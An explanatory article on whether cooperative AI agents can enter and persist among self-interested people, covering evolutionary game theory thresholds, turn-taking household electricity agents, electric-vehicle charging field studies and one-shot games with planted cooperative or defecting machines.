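# Can Cooperative AI Agents Enter and Survive Among Self-Interested People?

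## What it means for cooperators to enter, spread and survive

A cooperative AI agent is a program that makes decisions on a person's behalf, or alongside people, and that gives something up when doing so benefits others. One example is a household scheduler that runs the washing machine at an inconvenient hour so that the whole street does not draw power at once. The neighbours may respond by using similar schedulers, or they may just enjoy the cheaper electricity. Researchers call this mix of human and machine decision-makers a *hybrid population*. They want to know whether cooperative machines can become established in one, what happens to everybody while only some people use them, and whether the arrangement lasts.

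Most of the tools come from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price started in 1973 to explain why fighting animals often hold back. It applies even without genes, to any population whose members gradually adopt more successful behaviour, including people who copy a neighbour's habits or buy the same gadget as a neighbour. The theory consists of mathematics and computer simulation, so experiments are needed to test whether real people behave as it assumes.

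It centers on the *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by looking after itself, yet all do worse if everyone does so. To *cooperate* is to give something up to benefit others, and to *defect* is to refuse to do so. *Free-riding* means benefiting from others' cooperation without cooperating in return.

### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators each get R (the reward), and two defectors each get P (the punishment). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The order T > R > P > S makes it a dilemma. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each get less than two cooperators do.

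The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma with only two parameters. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Each player gets b − c if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 2, 0, −1 and 3.

Studies of hybrid populations also use two games related to the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate and the best reply to a defector is to defect, so the obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust rather than temptation. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, each with a shovel. Each would prefer that the other dig, but would rather dig alone than have nobody dig. A lone cooperator among defectors therefore does badly in a stag hunt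 and well in a snowdrift game, so interpreting a model's results requires knowing which game it uses.

Players who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma have no selfish reason to cooperate. Repeating the game can give them one, as long as nobody knows which round is the last. If everybody knows, it makes sense to defect in the last round, so there is no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming that each round is followed by another with a fixed probability w, the *continuation probability*. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w).

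### Tit-for-tat among defectors

Take payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and a continuation probability of 0.9, so that a pair plays ten rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and from then on copies whatever the partner did last. A constant defector defects every time. Each row shows what one player expects to collect over a whole encounter:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
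|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection** | 14 | 10 |

Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 a round for ten rounds. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 5. Both then get 1 in each later round, of which there are nine on average.

A single tit-for-tat player in a population of defectors earns 9 from every encounter, while the defectors earn 10 from one another. The tit-for-tat player loses a point with each partner because it cooperates once before learning that the partner will not. The newcomer therefore fails, as would any other lone newcomer, because no strategy can earn more than 10 against a partner who always defects.

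The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton saw that a small group of cooperators can enter a population that a lone cooperator cannot, if the group's members meet one another more often than they would by chance. Let p be the fraction of a newcomer's encounters that are with fellow newcomers. The newcomer averages 30p + 9(1 − p). The natives are so numerous that they rarely meet a newcomer, so their average stays at 10. The newcomers average more than the natives when 21p > 1, which means more than 1/21 of their encounters (a little under 5%) are with each other.

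Suppose instead that there is no clustering, so everyone meets at random, and that a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat players average 9 + 21x. Defectors' average rises to 10 + 4x because they now also meet cooperators and exploit each of them once. Tit-for-tat does better than defection when 17x > 1, or when its share exceeds 1/17 (about 6%).

Both figures depend heavily on how long relationships last. If the continuation probability falls to 0.5, so that pairs play two rounds on average, a cluster needs a fifth of its encounters to be internal. Under random mixing, no share of tit-for-tat players is enough, because a defector now earns 6 against a tit-for-tat player, the same as another tit-for-tat player would. In the donation game, tit-for-tat players can hold out against a lone defector only if w is greater than c/b.

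Being selective about whom to cooperate with matters as much as clustering. Tit-for-tat players are *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate only with those who cooperate or have a good reputation. *Unconditional cooperators* cooperate with everyone, including defectors. In the ten-round example, an unconditional cooperator gets 0 from a defector instead of 9, so members of a cluster would need more than a third of their encounters to be with each other to beat the natives' 10. Under random mixing, unconditional cooperators would always earn less than defectors, because a defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator it meets.

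Once nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat and earns 30, a defector gets 14 from the residents and 10 from fellow defectors. Its average stays below 30 however much defectors cluster, so a small group of defectors cannot break back in by clustering, the way a small group of cooperators can break into a defecting population.

### From payoffs to growth

Knowing who earns more does not yet say how a population changes. The standard model is the *replicator equation*, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

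dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of players using strategy i, fᵢ is their payoff and f̄ is the average payoff over all players. For tit-for-tat against constant defection with random mixing, the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1). Tit-for-tat dies out if its share starts below 1/17 and takes over the whole population if it starts above. *Invasion* is the growth of a strategy from a small minority in a population that plays another, so tit-for-tat can invade only if its share gets above 1/17.

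The replicator equation supposes an infinite population and no luck. Models of people and machines more often use a finite population whose members copy one another. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, a study of fixed machines among people who play one-shot games, use a common version. A player looks at one other individual, takes the difference d between that individual's payoff and their own, and switches to the other's strategy with probability

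p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

The *imitation strength* β, also called the intensity of selection, measures how strongly copying depends on differences in payoff. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and every comparison leads to copying with probability 0.5. The lone tit-for-tat player who earns 9 while the defectors earn 10 copies a defector with probability 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.73 at β = 1. When β is very large, the better earner is nearly always the one copied.

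Once luck enters, a strategy at a disadvantage can sometimes get through, and the question becomes how often. The *fixation probability* is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy eventually takes over the whole population. In a population of N it is

ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃ + …)

where the sum runs on until it includes all the ratios up to the one for N − 1 newcomers. Each r compares two chances at a given moment: that the newcomers' number falls by one, and that it rises by one. If the strategy makes no difference to payoffs, every r equals 1 and the fixation probability is 1/N, which serves as the yardstick. Anything above 1/N means that selection, taken over the whole journey, favours the newcomer.

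Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) proved in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* that a single player using a strategy like tit-for-tat can clear that threshold among defectors, even though it starts out earning less than everyone else. The running example shows how. In a population of 100, tit-for-tat players earn less than defectors while there are seven or fewer of them, and more once there are eight. The strategy therefore needs luck to spread to eight players, after which its higher payoffs help it spread further. With the copying rule above and β = 0.1, the fixation probability is about 4.4%, above the 1% threshold. With β = 1 it falls to about 0.4%, because players who respond sharply to payoffs rarely copy someone who earns less, and the newcomer needs them to do so early on. Whether selection favours the cooperator can therefore depend on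 β, even when the game and the strategies stay the same, and the game itself does not determine β.

### Why repeated cooperation is never fully secure

So far tit-for-tat looks fragile on the way in and solid afterwards. The solidity is partly an artefact of having considered only two strategies.

The usual strict test for staying power is *evolutionary stability*. Write E(A, B) for what a player using A earns against a player using B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, either

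E(S, S) > E(M, S), or E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

A strategy passes this test if a rare deviant either does worse against the residents than they do against each other, or does equally well against them but worse against its own kind than the residents do against it. Tit-for-tat passes against constant defection, by 30 to 14. It fails against unconditional cooperation because nobody in that population ever defects, so the two strategies behave identically and all four scores tie at 30.

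Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no pure strategy (one that never chooses moves at random) is evolutionarily stable when the game repeats. They argued that this undercut several of Axelrod's conclusions about the evolution of reciprocity.

When unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players earn the same payoff, selection favors neither, so the number of unconditional cooperators can drift up or down by chance. Suppose they reach a share a of an otherwise tit-for-tat population, and one defector appears. The defector earns 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 50 from each unconditional cooperator, or 14 + 36a on average, while everyone else earns about 30. Once a passes 4/9, the defector earns more than the others. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's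 Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, in which one strategy spreads by chance and allows another to invade that could not have done so alone.

The same thing could happen among artificial agents. If every agent in a market has cooperated for years, a version without the code for retaliation would be simpler to maintain, and its owners would see no difference in performance until a defector arrived.

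Defection is not permanent either, because the same route can also lead from defection to cooperation. Among constant defectors, a player who defects first and copies thereafter (suspicious tit-for-tat) behaves just like the rest and can spread by luck. A player who cooperates for two rounds before starting to copy can then draw these suspicious players into lasting cooperation, since they copy its first cooperative move in round two and both sides cooperate from then on. With the running payoffs, such a player earns 27 from a suspicious partner and about 8 from a constant defector, so it beats the natives' 10 once roughly a tenth of the population is suspicious.

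García and van Veelen searched for these paths in computer simulations. Their players were finite-state automata, simple machines that move between internal states and play one action in each. Random mutations could add, delete or rewire states, with no limit on the number of states. Populations of 512 and 1,024 repeatedly gained and lost cooperation. García and van Veelen report that indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

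They also argue that more sophisticated players, including clever machines, would not end the cycle, because their theory covers every deterministic rule for playing the game, even rules that no computer could run. The average level of cooperation depends on which new strategies people or programmers tend to try. This is a strong result about whether cooperation lasts for ever, but a much weaker guide to how long a spell of cooperation lasts. That length matters in practice, since forty good years on an electricity grid would be valuable even if a collapse followed.

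There is one known exception. Boyd later showed, in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake. Mistakes break ties between strategies that otherwise play identically against each other, such as unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat, because they respond differently to an accidental defection. To be stable, a strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible history of play, including histories that only a mistake could produce. Constant defection meets this condition, but tit-for-tat does not. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players fall into alternating retaliation, and with the running example's payoffs, the player whose turn it is to retaliate would earn about 26 by doing so and 30 by letting it go.

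The choice of strategies in a model can therefore affect how much cooperation it predicts. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated a repeated game with only tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and constant defection, and then again with every strategy that reacts to the partner's last move. The three-strategy version overstated cooperation by a modest but noticeable amount. Two of its three strategies are cooperative, so even random copying favours cooperators. They also note that an engineer can stabilise cooperation fairly easily if the possible deviations are known in advance, but the inner workings of commercial agents are unlikely to become fully transparent, and a designer may not know which strategies an agent will meet.

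### Entering, helping and lasting

When the cooperators are machines, asking whether cooperation succeeds means asking three questions that can have different answers. Can a cooperator enter a population that has none? How does partial adoption affect everyone's outcome? Does the mixed population last?

An *adopter* hands decisions to a cooperative artificial agent, and a *non-adopter* does not. The *adoption share* is the fraction of the population, or of its interactions, made up of such agents. A *threshold share* is the smallest adoption share at which a stated improvement begins, and it is hard to interpret unless that improvement is specified.

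Suppose the tit-for-tat players of the running example are artificial agents that meet everyone at random, and that everybody earned 10 before they arrived. At an adoption share of 3%, adopters earn 9.63 and non-adopters 10.12. Partial adoption has raised the population's average slightly above 10, but adopters earn less than they did before and less than non-adopters, so the mixture will not last. At 10%, adopters earn 11.1 and non-adopters 10.4. Everyone earns more than before, and adoption spreads because adopters earn more than non-adopters.

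At 5% adoption, adopters earn 10.05 and non-adopters earn 10.20, so both groups earn more than the 10 they earned before anyone adopted, but non-adopters gain more. This happens between the two thresholds calculated earlier. Adopters earn more than the old payoff of 10 when adoption is above 1/21, but they earn more than their non-adopting neighbours only when it is above 1/17. Between those thresholds, an adopter who compares this year's payoff with the payoff before anyone adopted will be content, while one who compares it with a neighbour's will conclude that not adopting is better.

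Imitation runs on the comparison with the neighbour. Both the replicator equation and the copying rule contain only differences between current payoffs, and neither has any term for what a player used to earn. A strategy can therefore make its users richer than they were and still die out. (The neighbour who matters is the average non-adopter, and not the opponent in any one match. Tit-for-tat players never outscore the partner in front of them, and they prosper above the threshold because they do so well with each other.)

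In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) call an agent *entry-resilient* if its adopter ends up no worse off than before even when nobody else adopts. Tit-for-tat in the running example is not entry-resilient, since a lone adopter drops from 10 to 9. Perera and colleagues claim the property for their simulated electricity agents, but report that non-adopters sometimes gain more. Showing that a product is entry-resilient therefore answers the objection that early adopters will be punished, but does not show that people who watch their neighbours will want the product.

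How the machines got into the population matters just as much. In many models the researcher puts them there and keeps them there, so these *planted* agents cannot be driven out, however badly they do. Booker and colleagues, for instance, place a set number of machines among people. The machines are *fixed agents*, which means that the designer sets their behaviour and their payoffs affect neither their behaviour nor their number. The people are *adaptive players*, who change their strategies in response to what they earn.

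If more than 1/17 of everyone's encounters are with planted tit-for-tat agents, the population starts past the threshold, and adaptive players who try tit-for-tat benefit immediately. Even if drift and defection later undid those players' cooperation, the planted agents would still be there to restart it. But someone has to keep funding the agents, which may lose money in every encounter with a defector, and fixing their number in a model assumes that this funding continues.

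*Adopted* agents have no such protection, because their owners bought them, can see what they cost, and can switch them off. A result about planted agents shows how people respond to a steady supply of machine cooperation, which is what a government or platform planning to provide it needs to know. For a product sold to the public, the model should also include the owner's choice and whatever the owner compares the cost with.

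## Household electricity agents that take turns

Perera and colleagues ask directly whether the first households to install a cooperative agent are worse off for doing so. Their agents decide when to run appliances. The price of electricity rises with total demand because the grid operator uses its cheapest generators first, then more expensive ones as needed. All of the evidence comes from mathematics and simulation.

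In the simplest example, two households each have an appliance that draws 5 kilowatts for ten hours, and both want to start at the same time. A kilowatt-hour costs $5 when one appliance is running and $10 when both are, so households that start together pay $500 each. If one waits ten hours for the other to finish, each pays $250 for electricity, but the one that waits also bears $300 of inconvenience (at $30 an hour), which brings its cost to $550. The total for both households falls from $1,000 to $800, but the one that waited is $50 worse off.

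A shorter delay doesn't solve the problem, because each hour of waiting saves the mover $25 on electricity but costs it $30 in inconvenience. A household that looks only at its own costs won't wait even one hour, although each hour would also save the neighbour $25.

The waste can be larger with more households. Perera and colleagues simulated neighbourhoods using Australian appliance and market data, and each household's program learned by trial and error to cut its own costs. Over 130 test days with six households, the highest total cost was more than double the highest under a central planner's optimal schedules.

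### Taking turns

To find out when cooperation can be worthwhile, the study reduces the problem to one choice a day: stay at the preferred time or move away from it. Running alone at the preferred time costs 0, and running there together costs each household 1. Moving while the neighbour stays costs 1 + p, so p is the mover's extra cost compared with both staying. If both move, they still run at the same time, just at the other hour.

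| Cost to the household | Neighbour stays | Neighbour moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Household stays** | 1 | 0 |
| **Household moves** | 1 + p | 2 + p |

Subtracting $250 from every cost in the dollar example and dividing by 250 gives the case p = 0.2. Staying is cheaper whatever the neighbour does if p is above 0, and the pair as a whole gains from one of them moving if p is below 1.

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, two households that both move get the worst result of all. They do best by alternating, each moving every other day. Each then pays (1 + p)/2 a day on average, or $400 instead of $500 in the dollar example.

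Alternation needs a future, so the game repeats with a continuation probability, here written δ. Perera and colleagues examine the eight rules that respond only to the neighbour's last choice, and keep the three that can form an equilibrium:

- A *stayer* never moves.
- A *second mover* starts at the preferred time and then mirrors, doing each day what the neighbour did the day before.
- A *first mover* starts away from the preferred time and then mirrors.

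A first mover and a second mover start alternating without further agreement. Two second movers both stay at the preferred time forever. Two first movers both choose the inconvenient hour every day, even though they follow tit-for-tat, which keeps two players cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

Moving first against a second mover is worthwhile if p < δ. The first mover gives up p today. With probability δ there is a tomorrow, when it has the preferred time to itself and saves 1.

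That condition makes turn-taking possible, but not necessarily likely. Perera and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the replicator equation with p = 0.5, each starting from a random mix of the three rules. They used two populations and paired each household only with households from the other one, because turn-taking needs partners in different roles. At δ = 0.51, when a relationship lasts about two days on average, most runs ended with every household choosing the preferred time. At δ = 0.95, when it lasts about twenty days, a larger proportion of runs ended in turn-taking.

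The cost formulas show why. Suppose a household's neighbours are a mix of stayers and second movers. At δ = 0.51, moving first cuts the household's costs by less than 1% against a second mover and raises them by about 25% against a stayer, so it lowers average costs only if more than 97% of the neighbours are second movers. At δ = 0.95, that threshold drops to about 10%.

### A bonus that exists only in training

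A program that learns by trial and error works toward a reward its designer specifies. Adding to that reward is called *reward shaping*. Perera and colleagues give their agents a bonus for successful cooperation. The bonus is only a number used in training, so it does not itself lower the owner's bill.

The agent earns it under three conditions. It must have given something up, which it checks by comparing its costs with those of the cheapest schedule available to it, given everyone else's demand. Its own costs must be lower than their recent average, and everyone else's costs must be lower than usual. The last two conditions are used as indirect evidence that somebody has returned the favour, because a household that keeps moving its electricity use for a neighbour who never reciprocates would see the neighbour's costs fall but not its own.

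The bonus equals what the agent gave up divided by its total cost, multiplied by a large constant, Ω. The agent adds up costs over two-day episodes, which are just long enough for each side to take one turn. In training, when an episode earned the bonus, the bonus counted for 99% of the reward and the actual cost for 1%.

The agent needs to know only total demand and the price. It never learns which neighbour did what, or when anyone prefers to do the washing. That protects privacy, and households don't have to trust a central scheduler or report their preferences to it truthfully.

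In the fuller simulation, two agents learned to alternate when each had one appliance. When each had two, they could settle into either a good or a bad arrangement, and the bonus made them reach the good one more often. In the simpler game, with Ω = 100, the populations settled into taking turns at both δ = 0.51 and δ = 0.95. At p = 0.5, costs fell by about 25%.

That 25% is an average over the two roles, since (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. At δ = 0.51, the first mover pays about 0.99 a day and the second mover only about 0.51, because the relationship has a roughly even chance of ending before the second mover's turn to give way.

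### Testing the entry claim

Both populations had the bonus in those runs. To study partial adoption, Perera and colleagues gave the bonus to one population and left the other with ordinary costs. Both had lower costs than if nobody had adopted, which is the basis for calling the agents entry-resilient. Non-adopters gained more than adopters when δ was low, because adopters more often moved first.

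Their own cost formulas allow a closer test. The table gives costs per day at p = 0.5 when the adopter is the first mover:

| | δ = 0.51 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody adopts** | 1 | 1 |
| **Adopter, if the neighbour mirrors** | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| **Neighbour who mirrors** | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| **Adopter, if the neighbour never moves** | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| **Neighbour who never moves** | 0.51 | 0.95 |

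At δ = 0.51 the agent passes the test by less than 1%, and only if the neighbour mirrors. The neighbour has almost no reason to. It pays 0.507 by mirroring and 0.510 by never moving, so the adopter's fate hangs on a decision that hardly matters to the person making it. If the neighbour never moves, the adopter pays about a quarter more than before and the claim fails. (The loss comes from a single bad day, because a first mover that gets nothing back stays put from then on. It weighs heavily when relationships last only two days.)

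The bonus also makes the agent too willing to take that risk. At δ = 0.51, a household that cared only about its own costs should move first only if more than 97% of its neighbours would mirror. In the simplified game, the bonus at this δ is worth 49, while the largest real cost is 2.5, so an agent that counts the bonus will move first even if only about 0.5% of neighbours mirror. When the share is between about 0.5% and 97%, training rewards the agent for moving first even though this costs its owner money.

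In the simulation this problem can correct itself, because non-adopters who face first movers do very slightly better by mirroring and can gradually learn to do so. Perera and colleagues report the costs at the end of this process. An owner would first have to live through the learning period, which could be long because the neighbours gain so little by changing.

The claim looks much stronger at δ = 0.95, where an adopter saves 23% if the neighbour mirrors and loses about 3% if the neighbour never moves. The neighbour also has a good reason to mirror, because never moving would raise its cost from 0.73 to 0.95. But the bonus is less necessary at this δ, because turn-taking more often emerges without it.

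So a lot depends on which δ is realistic. Neighbours often share a street for years, which would put the daily continuation probability well above 0.95. Perera and colleagues also read δ as patience, and argue that real consumers are not patient enough for a value close to one. That may be true of people who decide each morning whether to put off the washing, but it is less obviously true of a program, which could wait months for a favour without discounting it.

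They also make the stronger claim that a cost-minimising agent gains by adopting whether or not its opponent does. Their formulas contradict this. Against an adopter who moves first at δ = 0.51, a household pays about 0.51 if it doesn't adopt, but an average of 0.75 if it does and the two share the roles evenly.

### Would adoption spread?

At δ = 0.51 an adopter pays about twice as much as a neighbour who hasn't adopted, and this gap drives imitation. Under the copying rule described earlier, with an imitation strength of 10, an adopter who looks at a mirroring non-adopter switches back with probability 0.99 at δ = 0.51 and about 0.60 at δ = 0.95. Cooperative cars among human drivers produce a similar pattern of costs.

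The simulation of partial adoption leaves this out. Every household in one population uses the agent, none in the other does, and two adopters never meet. Each household copies only members of its own population, so no household ever takes up the agent or gives it up, and the share of adopters cannot change.

The same cost formulas support a rough calculation for a single population in which households meet in pairs at random. Assume that adopters move first when they meet a non-adopter, share the roles evenly with each other, and switch to whatever is currently cheaper. At p = 0.5 the result depends on how non-adopters behave:

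| | δ = 0.51 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-adopters mirror** | Adoption settles near 3% | Adoption settles near 92% |
| **Non-adopters never move** | Adoption dies out | Adoption dies out below 11% and takes over above it |

When non-adopters mirror, the adoption choice is a snowdrift game, so adoption grows from zero and stops partway, at a share of 2(δ − p)/((1 + δ)(1 − p)). When non-adopters never move, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma in short relationships and a stag hunt in long ones. A seller of such agents would therefore need to know whether ordinary households respond to favours. If they don't, about a ninth of the population must adopt even an agent suited to long relationships before it can spread by itself.

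Partial adoption also appeared in an earlier model of home batteries. *Agent-Based Micro-Storage Management for the Smart Grid* (2010) studied software agents that manage these batteries and found an equilibrium in which 38% of British households owned one. That share was also best for society as a whole in the model, so incomplete adoption need not be a failure.

### From two households to a street

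An agent can easily mirror one neighbour, but in a street of a hundred houses, an agent that sees only total demand cannot tell which households shifted their use yesterday or whose turn it is today. The training bonus should help, since it responds to totals, but the experiments in which agents learned to use it had only two households. Perera and colleagues note that the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of appliances. They also note that agents can't synchronise their learning, and that their own agents don't actively try to draw others into cooperation.

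*Incentivising Prosocial Behaviour in Community Energy Using Multi-agent Systems* (Brooks, Powers and Borg, 2025) simulates larger communities with a record of who owes whom favours. Every household has an agent and receives four random one-hour slots a day for its appliances, which the agents then swap. Selfish agents accept only swaps that bring them a slot they want. Social agents also repay past favours if they don't lose a slot they want by doing so. At the end of each day, an agent may copy another that got more of its preferred slots.

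Half the agents started out social. When all hours were equally popular, the social strategy took over in all 100 runs. Brooks and colleagues then used demand data from a British household survey, and with 96 households the social strategy took over in 56 of 100 runs, close to the 50 expected if the strategies were equally good and luck decided the winner. When most people want the same hours, there are fewer useful swaps. Agents can also build up credit while social, then turn selfish and spend it.

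The social strategy took over more often in smaller communities, because favours build up faster among agents that meet often. It did so in 84 of 100 runs with 24 households and in only one run with 192. Mixing households with different habits also helped. A community of 96 households, half pensioners and half younger people, all living alone, became fully social in 90 runs.

These are good results for small, varied communities, especially since a fully social community of 96 satisfied about 72% of requests, compared with 58% for a fully selfish one. But they are weak evidence about entry, because cooperators begin as half the population and even the selfish agents take part in the exchange. Cooperation also requires little sacrifice, since a social agent never gives up an hour it wanted, whereas the first mover in the two-household game has to.

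### Devices that follow the same tariff

Many households already own devices that can shift their electricity use automatically, most importantly electric cars. These devices run when electricity is cheap and don't cooperate, but they provide evidence of what happens when many households shift their use at once.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, ran a randomised field experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta. One group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home in off-peak hours. A second group earned the same rate for all home charging in return for letting an app schedule it. A control group got nothing. Too few neighbours own electric cars to overload a real transformer (the equipment that connects a handful of homes to the grid), so the researchers sorted the cars into sets of ten and calculated the load each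 set would have put on a shared transformer.

The off-peak reward moved charging out of the evening, as intended, and cut evening overloads by about 70%. But off-peak overloads rose by 133%, because the cars began charging together when the off-peak period started. Average maximum demand was 24% higher than the control group's. In the two-household game, this corresponds to both households switching to the other hour and still using power at the same time.

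When the app charged the cars in sequence instead, maximum demand was 17% below the control group's. This shows that taking turns under central control can reduce maximum demand, but not that independent agents would find the same arrangement. The drivers also received money for taking part.

A real transformer in Denmark shows the same pattern. Brylle, Andersen and Madsen (2026), in *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs*, examined metered demand at a substation in a residential area with many electric cars. Load exceeded the transformer's rating by up to 50%, and 76% of the overloads fell between midnight and six in the morning, when electricity was cheapest. The network tariff encouraged the overloads because its fixed timetable classes those hours as low-load.

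Smart thermostats can shift demand the way cars do. In a large randomised trial of these thermostats, *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology* found that households cut peak consumption by up to 48% and moved a substantial amount of it to off-peak hours.

In simulations, a small share of price-following cars can create a new peak in demand. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) cites a model of 400 Massachusetts households in which the new peak exceeds the old evening peak once 15% of the households have electric cars. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of price-following cars and local grids. Nearly all of them report a new peak, including five of the six that use field data.

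Hirth, who runs an electricity consultancy, nevertheless thinks the simulations exaggerate. Of the 38 in the review, 34 hold the price fixed however many cars respond to it. In reality, a national fleet that charges in the cheapest hour makes that hour more expensive. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with price-following cars. The local peak rose by 260% with fixed prices, after allowing for the extra electricity the cars use, and by 5% when prices responded to demand.

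This is a serious objection to the more dramatic forecasts. It is weaker for a street that has more electric cars than the rest of the country, because one street's demand barely affects a national price. When Hirth cut the national fleet to a quarter of its size and left the local one unchanged, the local peak rose by 78% even with responsive prices. Early adopters often live near each other, so the first problems are likely to appear on streets like that.

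The turn-taking agents depend on the price in a similar way. In the two-household game, the price fully reflects what the two households do, so an agent can tell from it that its sacrifice helped somebody. A household whose price follows a fixed timetable or is set nationally each hour gets no such information about its own street. The agents would need a local price, or at least a public measure of local demand.

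Local prices do exist on a small scale. *Dynamic Grid Tariffs for Electric Vehicle Charging* describes an experiment at more than 300 public charging stations in Utrecht, where tariffs followed congestion on the local grid. It is the only field study in Hirth's review in which no new peak appeared. The transformers were congested 1.3% of the time instead of 1.6%. The designers had limited how much charging could use the cheapest rate to prevent a delayed peak.

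### Who signs up

The Alberta drivers overrode automated scheduling in fewer than 1% of sessions, but they had volunteered for a trial. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, found that ordinary owners are much less keen. Working with a Californian electricity supplier, they randomly assigned 12,174 households with electric cars to different offers, without first asking for volunteers. Some households were offered an app that would choose when to charge the car.

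Only 1.0% of households enrolled when the supplier offered no monthly payment. When it offered $40 a month, about 15% of the average electricity bill, 4.6% enrolled. Those who enrolled rarely turned on the automatic scheduling, although the app was supposed to have the car ready whenever they needed it.

This is discouraging for an agent that might save its first owners less than 1%. The comparison isn't exact, since the Californian households were handing control to their supplier's app, and people may feel differently about an agent that works for them. But Perera and colleagues assume that using the agent adds no drawbacks, and a dislike of giving up control would be one.

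People who switch automation on seem to leave it on. Resources' *Savings versus Comfort*, a study of 2,133 thermostat owners in Ontario, found that very few of those who turned on an automatic response to electricity prices later turned it off. The thermostats were saving their owners money, so the study doesn't show how long people would keep an agent that mostly saved their neighbours money. But it suggests that many owners rarely reconsider, so the number of adopters might fall more slowly than a model of imitation predicts.

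## One-shot games with machines that always cooperate or that discriminate

A household agent can stop giving way to a neighbour who never does, but an agent that meets each person only once learns what the person did too late to respond. Several models examine whether cooperative machines can still change how people behave in such encounters. In these models, machines make up a fixed share α of the population, everyone meets at random, and adaptive players stand for people. All of the evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, so "people" in this section means simulated people.

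### When people respond only to payoffs

Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, gave their machines a fixed probability of cooperating, whoever the partner is. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen partner, human or machine, cooperates. A person who cooperates instead of defecting gains, on average,

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

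R − T is the gain from cooperating with a cooperator, and S − P is the gain from cooperating with a defector. Under the replicator equation, human cooperation grows when the sum is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The machines affect this sum only by changing q. If a share x of the people and all of the machines cooperate, then q = α + (1 − α)x.

Guo and colleagues set R = 1 and P = 0 in every game. Their values for T and S give these results:

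| | T | S | Gain from cooperating | Machines always cooperate | Machines always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 − 0.1q | All people defect | All people defect |
| **Stag hunt** | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6q − 0.2 | All people cooperate if α is at least 1/3 | All people defect if α is at least 2/3 |
| **Snowdrift** | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.7q | All people defect if α is at least 5/7 | All people cooperate if α is at least 2/7 |

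In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from cooperating is negative for every q, so adding machines cannot make it positive. With these payoffs, cooperative machines even make defection slightly more attractive, because defecting gains 0.3 against a cooperator but only 0.2 against a defector. People still benefit from the machines, since with 10% cooperative machines, people who all defect earn 0.13 per encounter instead of nothing, while each machine loses 0.08.

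In the stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice once q exceeds 1/3. Without machines, cooperation therefore dies out unless more than a third of people start out cooperating. If a third of the population consists of machines that always cooperate, people come to cooperate from any starting point. If machines make up 20% of the population, about 17% of the people need to start out cooperating instead of 33%.

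This is the best case for planted machines. People's earnings rise from 0 to 1, and the machines could then be switched off, because universal cooperation among people sustains itself. Reaching that point by voluntary adoption would be harder, because a lone adopter earns −0.2 among defectors, so the agent is not entry-resilient. Adopters earn more than the old payoff of 0 once their share passes 1/6, but they earn more than defectors only once it passes 1/3.

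### Why defecting machines raise cooperation in the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Without machines, people settle where both choices give the same payoff, which happens when the share of the population that cooperates, q, is 5/7, or about 71%. Machines that always cooperate push q above 5/7, and some people respond by defecting. When these machines make up half the population, only 43% of the people cooperate. Machines that always defect lead more people to cooperate. If they make up 2/7 of the population, everyone else has to cooperate to keep q at 5/7.

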